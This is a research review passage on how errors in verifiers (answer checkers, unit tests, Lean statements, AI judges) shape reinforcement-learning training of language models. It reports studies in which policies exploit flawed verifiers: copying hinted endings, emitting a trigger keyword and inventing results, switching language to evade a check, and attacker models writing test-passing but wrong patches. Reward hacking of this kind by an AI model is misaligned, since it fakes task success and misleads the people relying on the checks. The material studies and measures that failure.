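With an FP of 0.2 and a J of 0.7, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs, so their rewards average 1, while the rewards for wrong outputs average 0. But a small J makes the corrected rewards very large, which amplifies noise and any error in the estimated rates.

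The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It multiplies an accepted output's contribution to the update by FN and a rejected output's by FN − 1, here 0.1 and −0.9. The multiplier then averages 0 for right outputs and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong outputs less likely. The average direction of the update is still correct, because probability taken from wrong outputs goes to right ones.

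To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the language model overturns one of the six rejections it sees. Scaled to all 60 rejections, the estimate is about ten false negatives among 50 correct answers, a rate of 20%. This assumes that all the answers the checker accepted are correct and that the language model judges the rejected ones correctly.

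A 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 31.6% on six maths benchmarks when trained on the checker's own rewards and 33.7% when trained with the forward correction. It averaged 30.1% when training gave credit for the overturned refusals without correcting the update.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting errors. Both corrections only shift or stretch the original score, and GRPO's usual normalisation cancels such changes. Cai and colleagues therefore did not divide by the group's standard deviation and, for the forward correction, did not subtract the group mean either. As a result, the corrected runs also differed from ordinary GRPO in their normalisation. The theory gives another reason to doubt that correcting errors explains the gain, because errors that depend only on whether an answer is actually correct already leave the average update direction correct.

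Corrections probably matter less than their assumption that errors are random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random flips are a poor model of rule-based verifiers, which always give the same verdict on the same answer. It adds that corrections need independent errors and accurately known error rates. Cai and colleagues also derive the effect that remains when errors depend on more than whether an output is correct. Among outputs that are all correct or all incorrect, the verifier's verdict may be correlated with the direction in which each output moves the policy. For example, if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often when they are confident, the policy is pushed towards confidence, and a correction based on average error rates doesn't remove that push.

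### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this push directly. They scored the same outputs with the gold reward and with another reward, then compared the updates that the two sets of scores would produce. An update is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter, so one can treat it as an arrow with a length and a direction. They split the second arrow into two parts:

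other update = (1 − β) × gold update + sideways part

Here β is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is missing under the other reward. The misdirection is the length of the sideways part relative to the gold update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes what the policy learns.

If each gold score flips independently with probability e, where e is below one half, then FP and FN both equal e and J is 1 − 2e. Before division by the standard deviation, the expected update is (1 − 2e) times the gold update. For example, flipping 20% of the scores shrinks the expected update to 60% of its length without changing its direction.

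Any single batch will still have a sideways part, because the flips happen to favour some outputs over others. A larger batch reduces its importance. If 100 arrows of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 10, the square root of 100. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of 100. For B arrows of length 1 with an average cosine of ρ between pairs, the length of the sum is

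√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ))

Even a small ρ matters in a large batch. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the gold updates from different problems had an average cosine of about 0.022 on problems where the model's most common answer was right. The sum of 256 such updates is about 2.6 times as long as it would be if they were unrelated. Independent errors grow only with the square root of the batch size, so the gold signal outgrows them. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

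Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping the same share of gold scores either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. The table gives the cosine between the resulting expected update and the gold update for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means the update points partly away from the gold update.

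| Share of scores flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These cosines include a correction for sampling noise. Two gold updates from different halves of the problems had a cosine of only 0.84, so without the correction even a perfect reward would have a cosine below 1. The correction divides the similarity between the two rewards' updates by a measure of how similar each reward's own updates are across the halves. Sampling error can push the corrected estimate above 1.

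The last row also shows that J can be an unreliable guide. If the rule flipped equal shares of right and wrong responses, J was still about 0.37, which means steady learning in Rad and colleagues' theory, but the actual update pointed slightly away from the gold update.

This partly answers the objection about verifiers that always repeat their mistakes. The effect on a batch depends on whether mistakes on different problems push the policy in the same direction. A missing test case in one problem may do little harm, but an answer checker that rejects every answer written as a fraction pushes the policy away from fractions on every problem where they come up.

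### Majority votes and learned reward models

The same measure can compare rewards from different sources. In majority-vote training, the policy answers each problem several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common answer. The reward is computed without checking whether that answer is correct, so this is a proxy objective based on the policy's own answers.

The majority-vote update had a cosine of 0.997 with the gold update (95% interval 0.989 to 1.006), although 7.5% of the majority-vote scores were wrong. Wilson and colleagues detected no difference in direction between the two updates on any of the five models they tested. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the update from an off-the-shelf learned reward model had a cosine of 0.982 with the gold update (0.974 to 0.991). The angle between them was about 11 degrees, which is small but more than sampling error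 would explain. Wilson and colleagues attribute it to the reward model favouring certain kinds of response on every problem. Rewarding length alone produced an update with a cosine of −0.42.

Majority voting works this well because training on a problem has so little effect on how the policy answers that same problem. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own outputs accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the policy answered it. In the first training batch of the 4-billion-parameter model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the full update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The wrong majorities had little in common, so their effects mostly cancelled, while what the policy learned from the other problems carried over to these.

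A short experiment could therefore find that majority votes train a policy about as well as an answer key. That result would be evidence that this policy's mistakes are scattered, but it would not show that an answer key is unnecessary in a subject where the policy makes the same conceptual error on many problems.

Two rewards that agree on one update can still lead to different results after many. Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested it on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after gold training. Doubling the majority-vote batch did not clearly close an earlier gap on the hardest problems, so noise within each batch is probably not the main cause. One possible cause is that errors add up over time. Across nine steps, they accumulated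 slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the gold signal.

The result for the learned reward model is even more limited. Wilson and colleagues measured its update only at the start and did not train a policy on it, so a cosine of 0.982 is little evidence about longer training.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

No theory yet covers exploitable errors as J covers random ones, but two papers from 2026 address part of the problem. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a verifier that accepts every right output and some wrong ones. For example, it might accept 50% of outputs at first, with 30% of those wrong, and later accept 60%, with half of those wrong. The reward would have risen, but the share of all outputs that are right would have fallen from 35% to 30%. The researchers prove that this share falls when the growing proportion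 of errors among accepted outputs lowers it by more than the rising acceptance rate raises it.

Their analysis identifies two causes of growth in the share of errors. First, accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. Second, a change that makes right outputs more likely relative to refused ones may also make accepted errors more likely relative to right outputs. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction, and if it is then large enough to outweigh the first, the share of errors falls.

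Researchers gave a 0.5-billion-parameter language model the task of replacing digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, and 40% outputs that it rejected, and then applied GRPO. On test prompts after this training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% of outputs were correct.

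J was never negative here. If the starting model reproduced its training mixture, the verifier accepted 30 of every 70 wrong outputs, which gives a J of 0.57. By the end, J had fallen almost to 0, although the verifier had not changed. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts learning in this situation because it assumes that every wrong output is equally likely to pass. In the digit task, copying the hint always passed, so the policy could raise its reward by switching from other wrong outputs to copying the hint.

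Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect such errors. The record contains the verifier's verdicts, which are the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. Detecting the errors requires an independent check of correctness on at least a sample of the outputs.

Gupta and Joshi infer from an idealised analysis that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that this amplification depends on how many problems share the same false positive. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one.

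Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded answers on an average problem. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. When one wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0%, but runs varied too much to call this a rise. At the next higher learning rate, it rose by about 60 percentage points. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, that answer also becomes less likely on the others. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model.

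For coding, this suggests that a trick that passes any test suite is more dangerous than a separate, unrelated gap in each suite. However, Li, Pandey and Chen planted the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began, and their model had only about 100,000 parameters. Moya and colleagues' condition describes the policy at one moment, so it cannot forecast a whole run. Neither theory predicts whether a policy will discover an exploit it has never produced.

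## Audits of how often tests, answer checkers and judges are wrong

The theory above takes a verifier's error rates as given. Researchers measure them by scoring a fixed set of outputs with both the verifier and a more trusted reference, then counting the disagreements. These audits show that, among outcome-grounded objectives, answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites err mostly by accepting incorrect programs.

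### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited such programs without anyone grading answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, the rejection must be a false negative.

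| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after clean-up | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-stage comparison (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify library, set to read LaTeX (the usual notation for typeset maths) | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify library, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows are settings of the same library, yet they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused 93.0% of the failures, so a policy could lose its reward for ending a right answer with a full stop. The three-stage checker accepted every rewrite it could process but gave no verdict on the other 12.7%. These become false negatives if the training code counts a missing verdict as zero.

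The 41-point spread needs careful interpretation because the four percentages come from overlapping but different sets of rewrites. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle. Real policies also don't produce these forms in equal proportions. The audit is therefore better evidence of which features cause errors than of how often they will occur with a given policy.

Xin also found that the three-stage checker gives false positives on large numbers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. When Xin changed correct answers by one, the checker rejected every wrong answer where the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every one where it was 10,000 or more. An average error rate would not show this threshold.

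Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, audited three rule-based checkers on model-written responses. They used the language model GPT-4o as the reference, after finding that its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and below 60% on general science questions. Rules that compare expressions can fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", because matching them requires converting units.

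Audits also use similar names for different fractions. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. This differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. If a checker accepts 60 of 100 answers, all 60 correctly, and 38.5% of the 40 it rejects are correct, then it has rejected about 15 of 75 correct answers. Its false-negative rate is about 20%.

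### Test suites

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because a program only has to work on the inputs the tests contain. HumanEval is a benchmark of short Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, the largest drops in success rates were 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts were counted. Stricter tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong.

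*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for the same weakness in larger tasks. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an AI model tried to write patches (code changes) that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix on further inputs, and counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from that fix.

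| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the task describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without an excerpt of the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter, since a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The audit's first version reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, almost the same figure as Gupta and Joshi give, but three of the tasks it counted turned out to accept only the real fix, which the attacker had reproduced. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable. Both samples are small, and the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

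A task that accepts a wrong patch does harm only if the policy writes one. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches from a coding agent's training data, all selected because they passed tests. On inputs that the task described, 19.4% behaved differently from the real fix. AI reviewers judged most of these differences harmless or unclear, but called 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. One of these wrong patches loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. In a newer training set from NVIDIA, the share judged wrong was 2.3%. No person checked the AI reviewers' verdicts.

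OpenAI looked for the opposite error in the same benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or description. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one suite imports a function by a name the description never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out.

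The two audits are compatible because each focused on cases where its kind of error was most likely. Rajan had a model attack the tests, while OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. Even if every other task in SWE-bench Verified were sound, the faulty tasks OpenAI found would make up 16% of the benchmark. The evaluation organisation METR ran a less selective check. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task.

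OpenAI's second reason for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark was that every leading model it tested could reproduce the real fix or details of the description for some tasks, presumably because they were in its training data. This worsens the first problem, because a model that has memorized the fix also knows the function name that the tests require. In a training experiment, a policy could therefore pass a faulty test suite for reasons unrelated to the reward it received.

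OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its maintainers have since repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan still found 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100 from the repaired version. Carefully designed verifiers can make fewer errors, at least on prepared examples. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a verifier that accepted 2% of wrong solutions and rejected 2% of right ones in 200 cases checked by people.

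### Passing tests and being merged

Software that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR asked four maintainers of three projects whether they would merge (add to the project) 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI agents' results by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

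After this adjustment, the agents' scores were still 24 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, so they are false positives on almost any view of the goal. Others were correct but badly written, and these count as errors only if the goal includes maintainable code. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so the gap may be different for current systems.

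Using merges as the reward would not solve the problem, because a merge is partly a judgement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about changes that had passed automated checks. When a change only added tests, 79.5% were likely to accept it without further explanation if a human had written it, compared with 61.5% if an AI had. METR's reviewers could not have had this bias, since they did not know who had written the changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effect of 30 merged fixes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster, and found that 18 succeeded. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

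### Proof checkers

With Lean, most errors are in the statement the policy has to prove. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five sets of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a proof that the statement was faulty. These totals count some problems several times because the variants overlap. Half of the 398 come from one set that introduced its statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

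Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. A mistake that makes a statement too easy lets the policy earn a reward without solving the intended problem. If the mistake makes the statement false, no proof can earn a reward, so training on it wastes computation but does not misdirect the policy. Two AI provers had solved none of 20 faulty statements. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected them, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

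*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of research problems formalized in Lean, reports 291 corrected mismatches between formal statements and the problems they were meant to express. The maintainers regularly run AI provers on the collection because an unexpected proof often reveals that a formal statement is wrong.

Experts can disagree about what a proof has established. An AI system proved a version of Problem 124, one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the system exploited a weaker statement than Erdős had intended, while *Formal Conjectures* describes the flaw as an unnecessary assumption that the proof never used. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the original wording of that problem was vague before anyone used Lean, so it was unclear whether the first AI proof answered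 the intended question.

### AI judges

When AI judges make mistakes, they mostly accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for a rule-based checker and an AI judge on MATH-500. They also give error rates for a learned reward model, but on a different set, in which researchers had made the wrong answers by corrupting right ones. The last column shows J.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
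|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AI judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model is an exception to the usual pattern, although artificially corrupted answers may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes. AI judges also vary widely. On responses with almost no content, the average false-positive rate ranged from 6.0% to 80.6% across four well-known models. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting these responses. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. One study estimated that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent votes.

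Judges do poorly at checking other verifiers. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave AI models 517 artificial records of coding sessions, about half of which contained cheating. The best model's detection score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it compared several. Rajan asked a judge whether newly written tests would catch a known wrong patch. Of the judge's yes answers, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 31 of those were right.

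Agreement with human scores can also be a misleading measure of a judge. Wahi found that judges gave too much credit for tidy structure and helpful comments in code that had serious faults when it ran. On a scale of 1 to 5, one judge's scores differed from the reference scores by an average of 0.96. An optimiser then replaced the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder, and the judge returned prose without any ratings. The evaluation software filled in its default rating of 3 throughout, and the average error fell to 0.92, even though a constant score would provide no training signal if used as a reward.

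### From an audit to a training run

The direction of the errors matters when an experimenter compares outcomes with judgements. In mathematics, replacing an answer checker with an AI judge changes the source of the reward, but it also replaces a verifier that rejects too many correct answers with one that accepts too many wrong ones. In coding, the tests already accept too many wrong solutions. If the judge does worse than the checker in mathematics but about as well as the tests in coding, that could mean that grounding matters more in mathematics or, more simply, that false positives harm training whatever their source.

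Measuring error rates before training helps, but the rates may change during training. As a policy improves, it solves harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. Huang and colleagues found that a widely used checker accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models. Wrong answers can also become harder to detect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an AI verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. These results compare different models, but Wang's arithmetic judges deteriorated similarly within single training runs.

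An audit can also miss a verifier error that will turn up in training. Suppose that one output in a thousand contains a phrase that always fools the verifier. A random sample of 200 outputs would contain no such phrase 82% of the time. A training run that samples 512 outputs per step would produce one about every two steps. On a hard problem where the other seven outputs in the group fail, the output with the phrase would get an advantage of 2.65, and the phrase would become more common.

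Audits that use an attacker can instead overestimate how often a test suite will pass wrong answers, because a policy may never exploit the flaws the attacker finds. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan found that 8% of tasks were hackable, but AI reviewers confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong. These patches came from benchmark runs, in which the models were not being trained on the test results. A policy trained on the same tests would have many more attempts and would be rewarded for each success.

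## Experiments that add known errors to a correct reward

Audits count a verifier's errors but don't measure how those errors affect a policy. Comparing policies trained with better and worse verifiers doesn't isolate the effect of these errors either, because the verifiers usually differ in other ways. For example, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained policies with three versions of a learned reward model that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The least accurate version produced a clearly worse policy, but its scores also bunched around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the most accurate version's scores. Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of lower accuracy from the effect of lower variance.

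Planting errors avoids this problem. The experimenter starts with a task where a program can check every answer exactly, then changes some rewards according to a known rule. The policy trains on the changed rewards while the experimenter records the gold reward. Apart from chance, any difference between this run and one without planted errors must come from the rule.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

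Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used this design with sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO. Every step used new problems, so the gold reward always measured performance on sums the policy had not seen. They planted five kinds of error:

- random false positives or random false negatives, at a rate of 20% or 50%;
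- false negatives for right answers in a particular format, such as outputs that contain LaTeX's opening marker for a displayed formula;
- false negatives for right answers written in English;
- false positives for near misses, meaning answers within 10% (or, in a looser version, 100%) of the true value;
- false positives for any output that contains a keyword, either "Certainly" or "python".

They sorted the resulting runs by how the gold reward changed during training. In a delay, it is lower than in the error-free run at first but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off too low. In a collapse, it falls, usually to near zero. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each policy solved on a single attempt.

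| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| False negatives for the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| False positives for near misses within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| False positives for "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
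| False positives for "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Within nearly every group, all answers then got the same reward, so the policy stopped learning before it could add reliably.

Systematic false negatives did less damage because the policy still had to answer correctly to earn any reward. In the English condition, the verifier at first rejected almost every correct answer, but Qwen got around this by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

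Delays are hard to tell from plateaus in a run of fixed length. When training ended, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind under 50% random false negatives, and only a longer run could show whether it would catch up. The plateau runs may also have improved less than they seem. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% of the problems, but sampling its answers less randomly raised this to 53.3%.

None of these conditions involved a judge, so even the collapse came from errors in a reward based on an exact check.

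### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Either keyword earned the full reward, whether or not the answer was correct. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" began with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote code, which it could not run, and made up the result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the gold reward, of outputs that contain the trigger. Suppose two of four outputs are right, so the gold advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The conditional advantage is +1 if the trigger appears only in the two right outputs, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong output, and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones.

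They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final gold reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the sum without the phrase |
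| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase when adding |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct working |

The two phrases with negative conditional advantages were almost equally associated with wrong answers, but only the common one caused a collapse. A policy that seldom produces a harmful phrase can learn from its right answers first, and the phrase disappears. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even if they are rare at first, because they accompany right answers. Once every output contains them, the rewards are all equal and the policy plateaus.

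The initial error rate is a poorer guide to policy performance. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided errors probably misdirected the policies by teaching them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using the exact check on every tenth step turned most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The flawed verifier then gave every output the same reward, so almost all the learning came from the exact check. Adding a small share of outcome-grounded reward could therefore make a large difference when a proxy objective has this kind of error.

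### Random flips

Lv and colleagues also added errors to the rewards for a set of 57,000 maths problems. They picked problems at random and reversed the reward for every output to them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of problems reversed, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. With 50% reversed, training collapsed. This fits the theory, since J is 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated errors poorly, but it also did worse than Qwen when there were no errors.

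Another of their experiments makes the result for Qwen less impressive. They ignored the answers and gave the policy a small reward for phrases such as "First I need to". Its score peaked at 70.2%, within six points of the score with an exact check, before its reasoning became too long to finish. Most of the improvement on this test therefore does not depend on accurate rewards, so the test is not very sensitive to errors in them.

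Which errors occur together may also matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 Python problems from MBPP with three unit tests each. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The researchers flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the final average reward on 90 other problems, scored without added errors, with the number of training runs in brackets.

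| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All three results for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| None: each result flips separately | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors on single programs, although several of these figures come from only one or two runs.

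The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. Reversing the rewards of a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to one group in ten, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its length. If every program in a group fails, reversal makes them all count as passing, and the advantages remain zero. Errors on single programs, by contrast, create differences within such a group. If all 16 programs fail and each has a 10% chance of being flipped, 81% of such groups will contain at least one false success, and the policy will move towards a wrong program. These updates add noise, though they have no consistent direction.

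Lv and colleagues claim the opposite, that flipping the rewards of single outputs only slows learning and barely affects the final result. The disagreement may be due to their use of PPO, which does not compare outputs within a group. Flipping the rewards for a problem with only wrong outputs would therefore make all of them look like successes.

Plesner and colleagues also tried to vary false positives and false negatives separately, but they applied each error to a whole group of programs at once. A false positive alone gave every program in the group full marks, and a false negative alone gave every program zero. Either error removes all differences in marks within the group, so a run with 30% false positives and 5% false negatives is practically equivalent to one with the rates swapped. The researchers point out that this experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse.

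### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

The experiments in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* added errors to the answer key. An earlier study had replaced the correct answers to maths problems with supposedly wrong ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on these answers brought the model within 5% of the accuracy it reached with the correct key. But at least 16.4% of them turned out to be right when rechecked. They had often been marked wrong because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker missed an equivalent form.

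Without these, training on wrong answers gave 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on the correct key. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box gave about the same accuracy as training on wrong answers. The policy trained on wrong answers also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both were allowed several attempts at each problem.

The training reward showed no sign of this. It was 149% higher on average with the wrong answer key than with the correct one, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers.

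Errors made by people caused similar losses. The researchers corrected errors in 372 of 600 database-query problems and trained five large models on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original version.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used the model's own mistakes, replacing correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. They found that up to 30% wrong labels did little harm in most settings. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong labels. From 50%, however, Qwen models did worse on graph puzzles and Llama models did worse on maths and science. Llama's training reward on maths was almost the same at every error rate, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

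### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The two papers' results differ less than their titles do. With 10% errors, reversed groups lowered Qwen's late-training score by 0.6 points in Plesner and colleagues' "good enough" paper (95% interval from 3.0 lower to 1.8 higher), and wrong labels lowered accuracy by 1.5% in *Noisy Data is Destructive*. With 50% errors, the "good enough" paper reports a much larger loss than the other paper, averaging 53.5 points with huge differences between runs. In *Noisy Data is Destructive*, five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, finished 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean labels.

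A rate of 50% means different things in the two experiments. Reversing the rewards for a problem makes every wrong answer pass, whereas a wrong label lets only one wrong answer pass. Let e be the share of problems with a wrong label, and q the share of wrong outputs that match it. If all problems are equally hard, the verifier accepts right outputs at a rate of 1 − e and wrong outputs at a rate of e × q, so

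J = 1 − e − e × q

With reversal, q is 1, so J is 0 when the error rate e is 0.5. If only a fifth of wrong outputs match the wrong label (q = 0.2), J is 0.4 at the same error rate, and the signal is still useful. When every label is wrong, J is −q, so the labels do more harm the more often the policy gives the same wrong answers as the labels.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, varied q almost directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems, some with wrong labels. The wrong labels were strings the model was unlikely to produce in one condition, and wrong answers the model had just given in the other.

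| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model was unlikely to produce | Labels the model had just produced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The percentages are averages over six maths benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8% before training. The policy learns nothing from a problem with an unreachable label, such as a false statement in Lean, but it isn't misled either. With 90% reachable labels, J is negative if more than a ninth of the wrong outputs match the label, and the policy did end up worse than before training.

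The papers also differ in whether the same errors recur. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, which happened about 33 times per problem. At a 10% error rate, a typical problem had its rewards reversed about three times and left correct about thirty times, whereas a wrong label stays wrong on every pass. Their results therefore support training with a verifier that makes occasional, unrelated mistakes, but they are weak evidence that training can tolerate a test suite that always misses the same bug.

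### Planted errors and real verifiers

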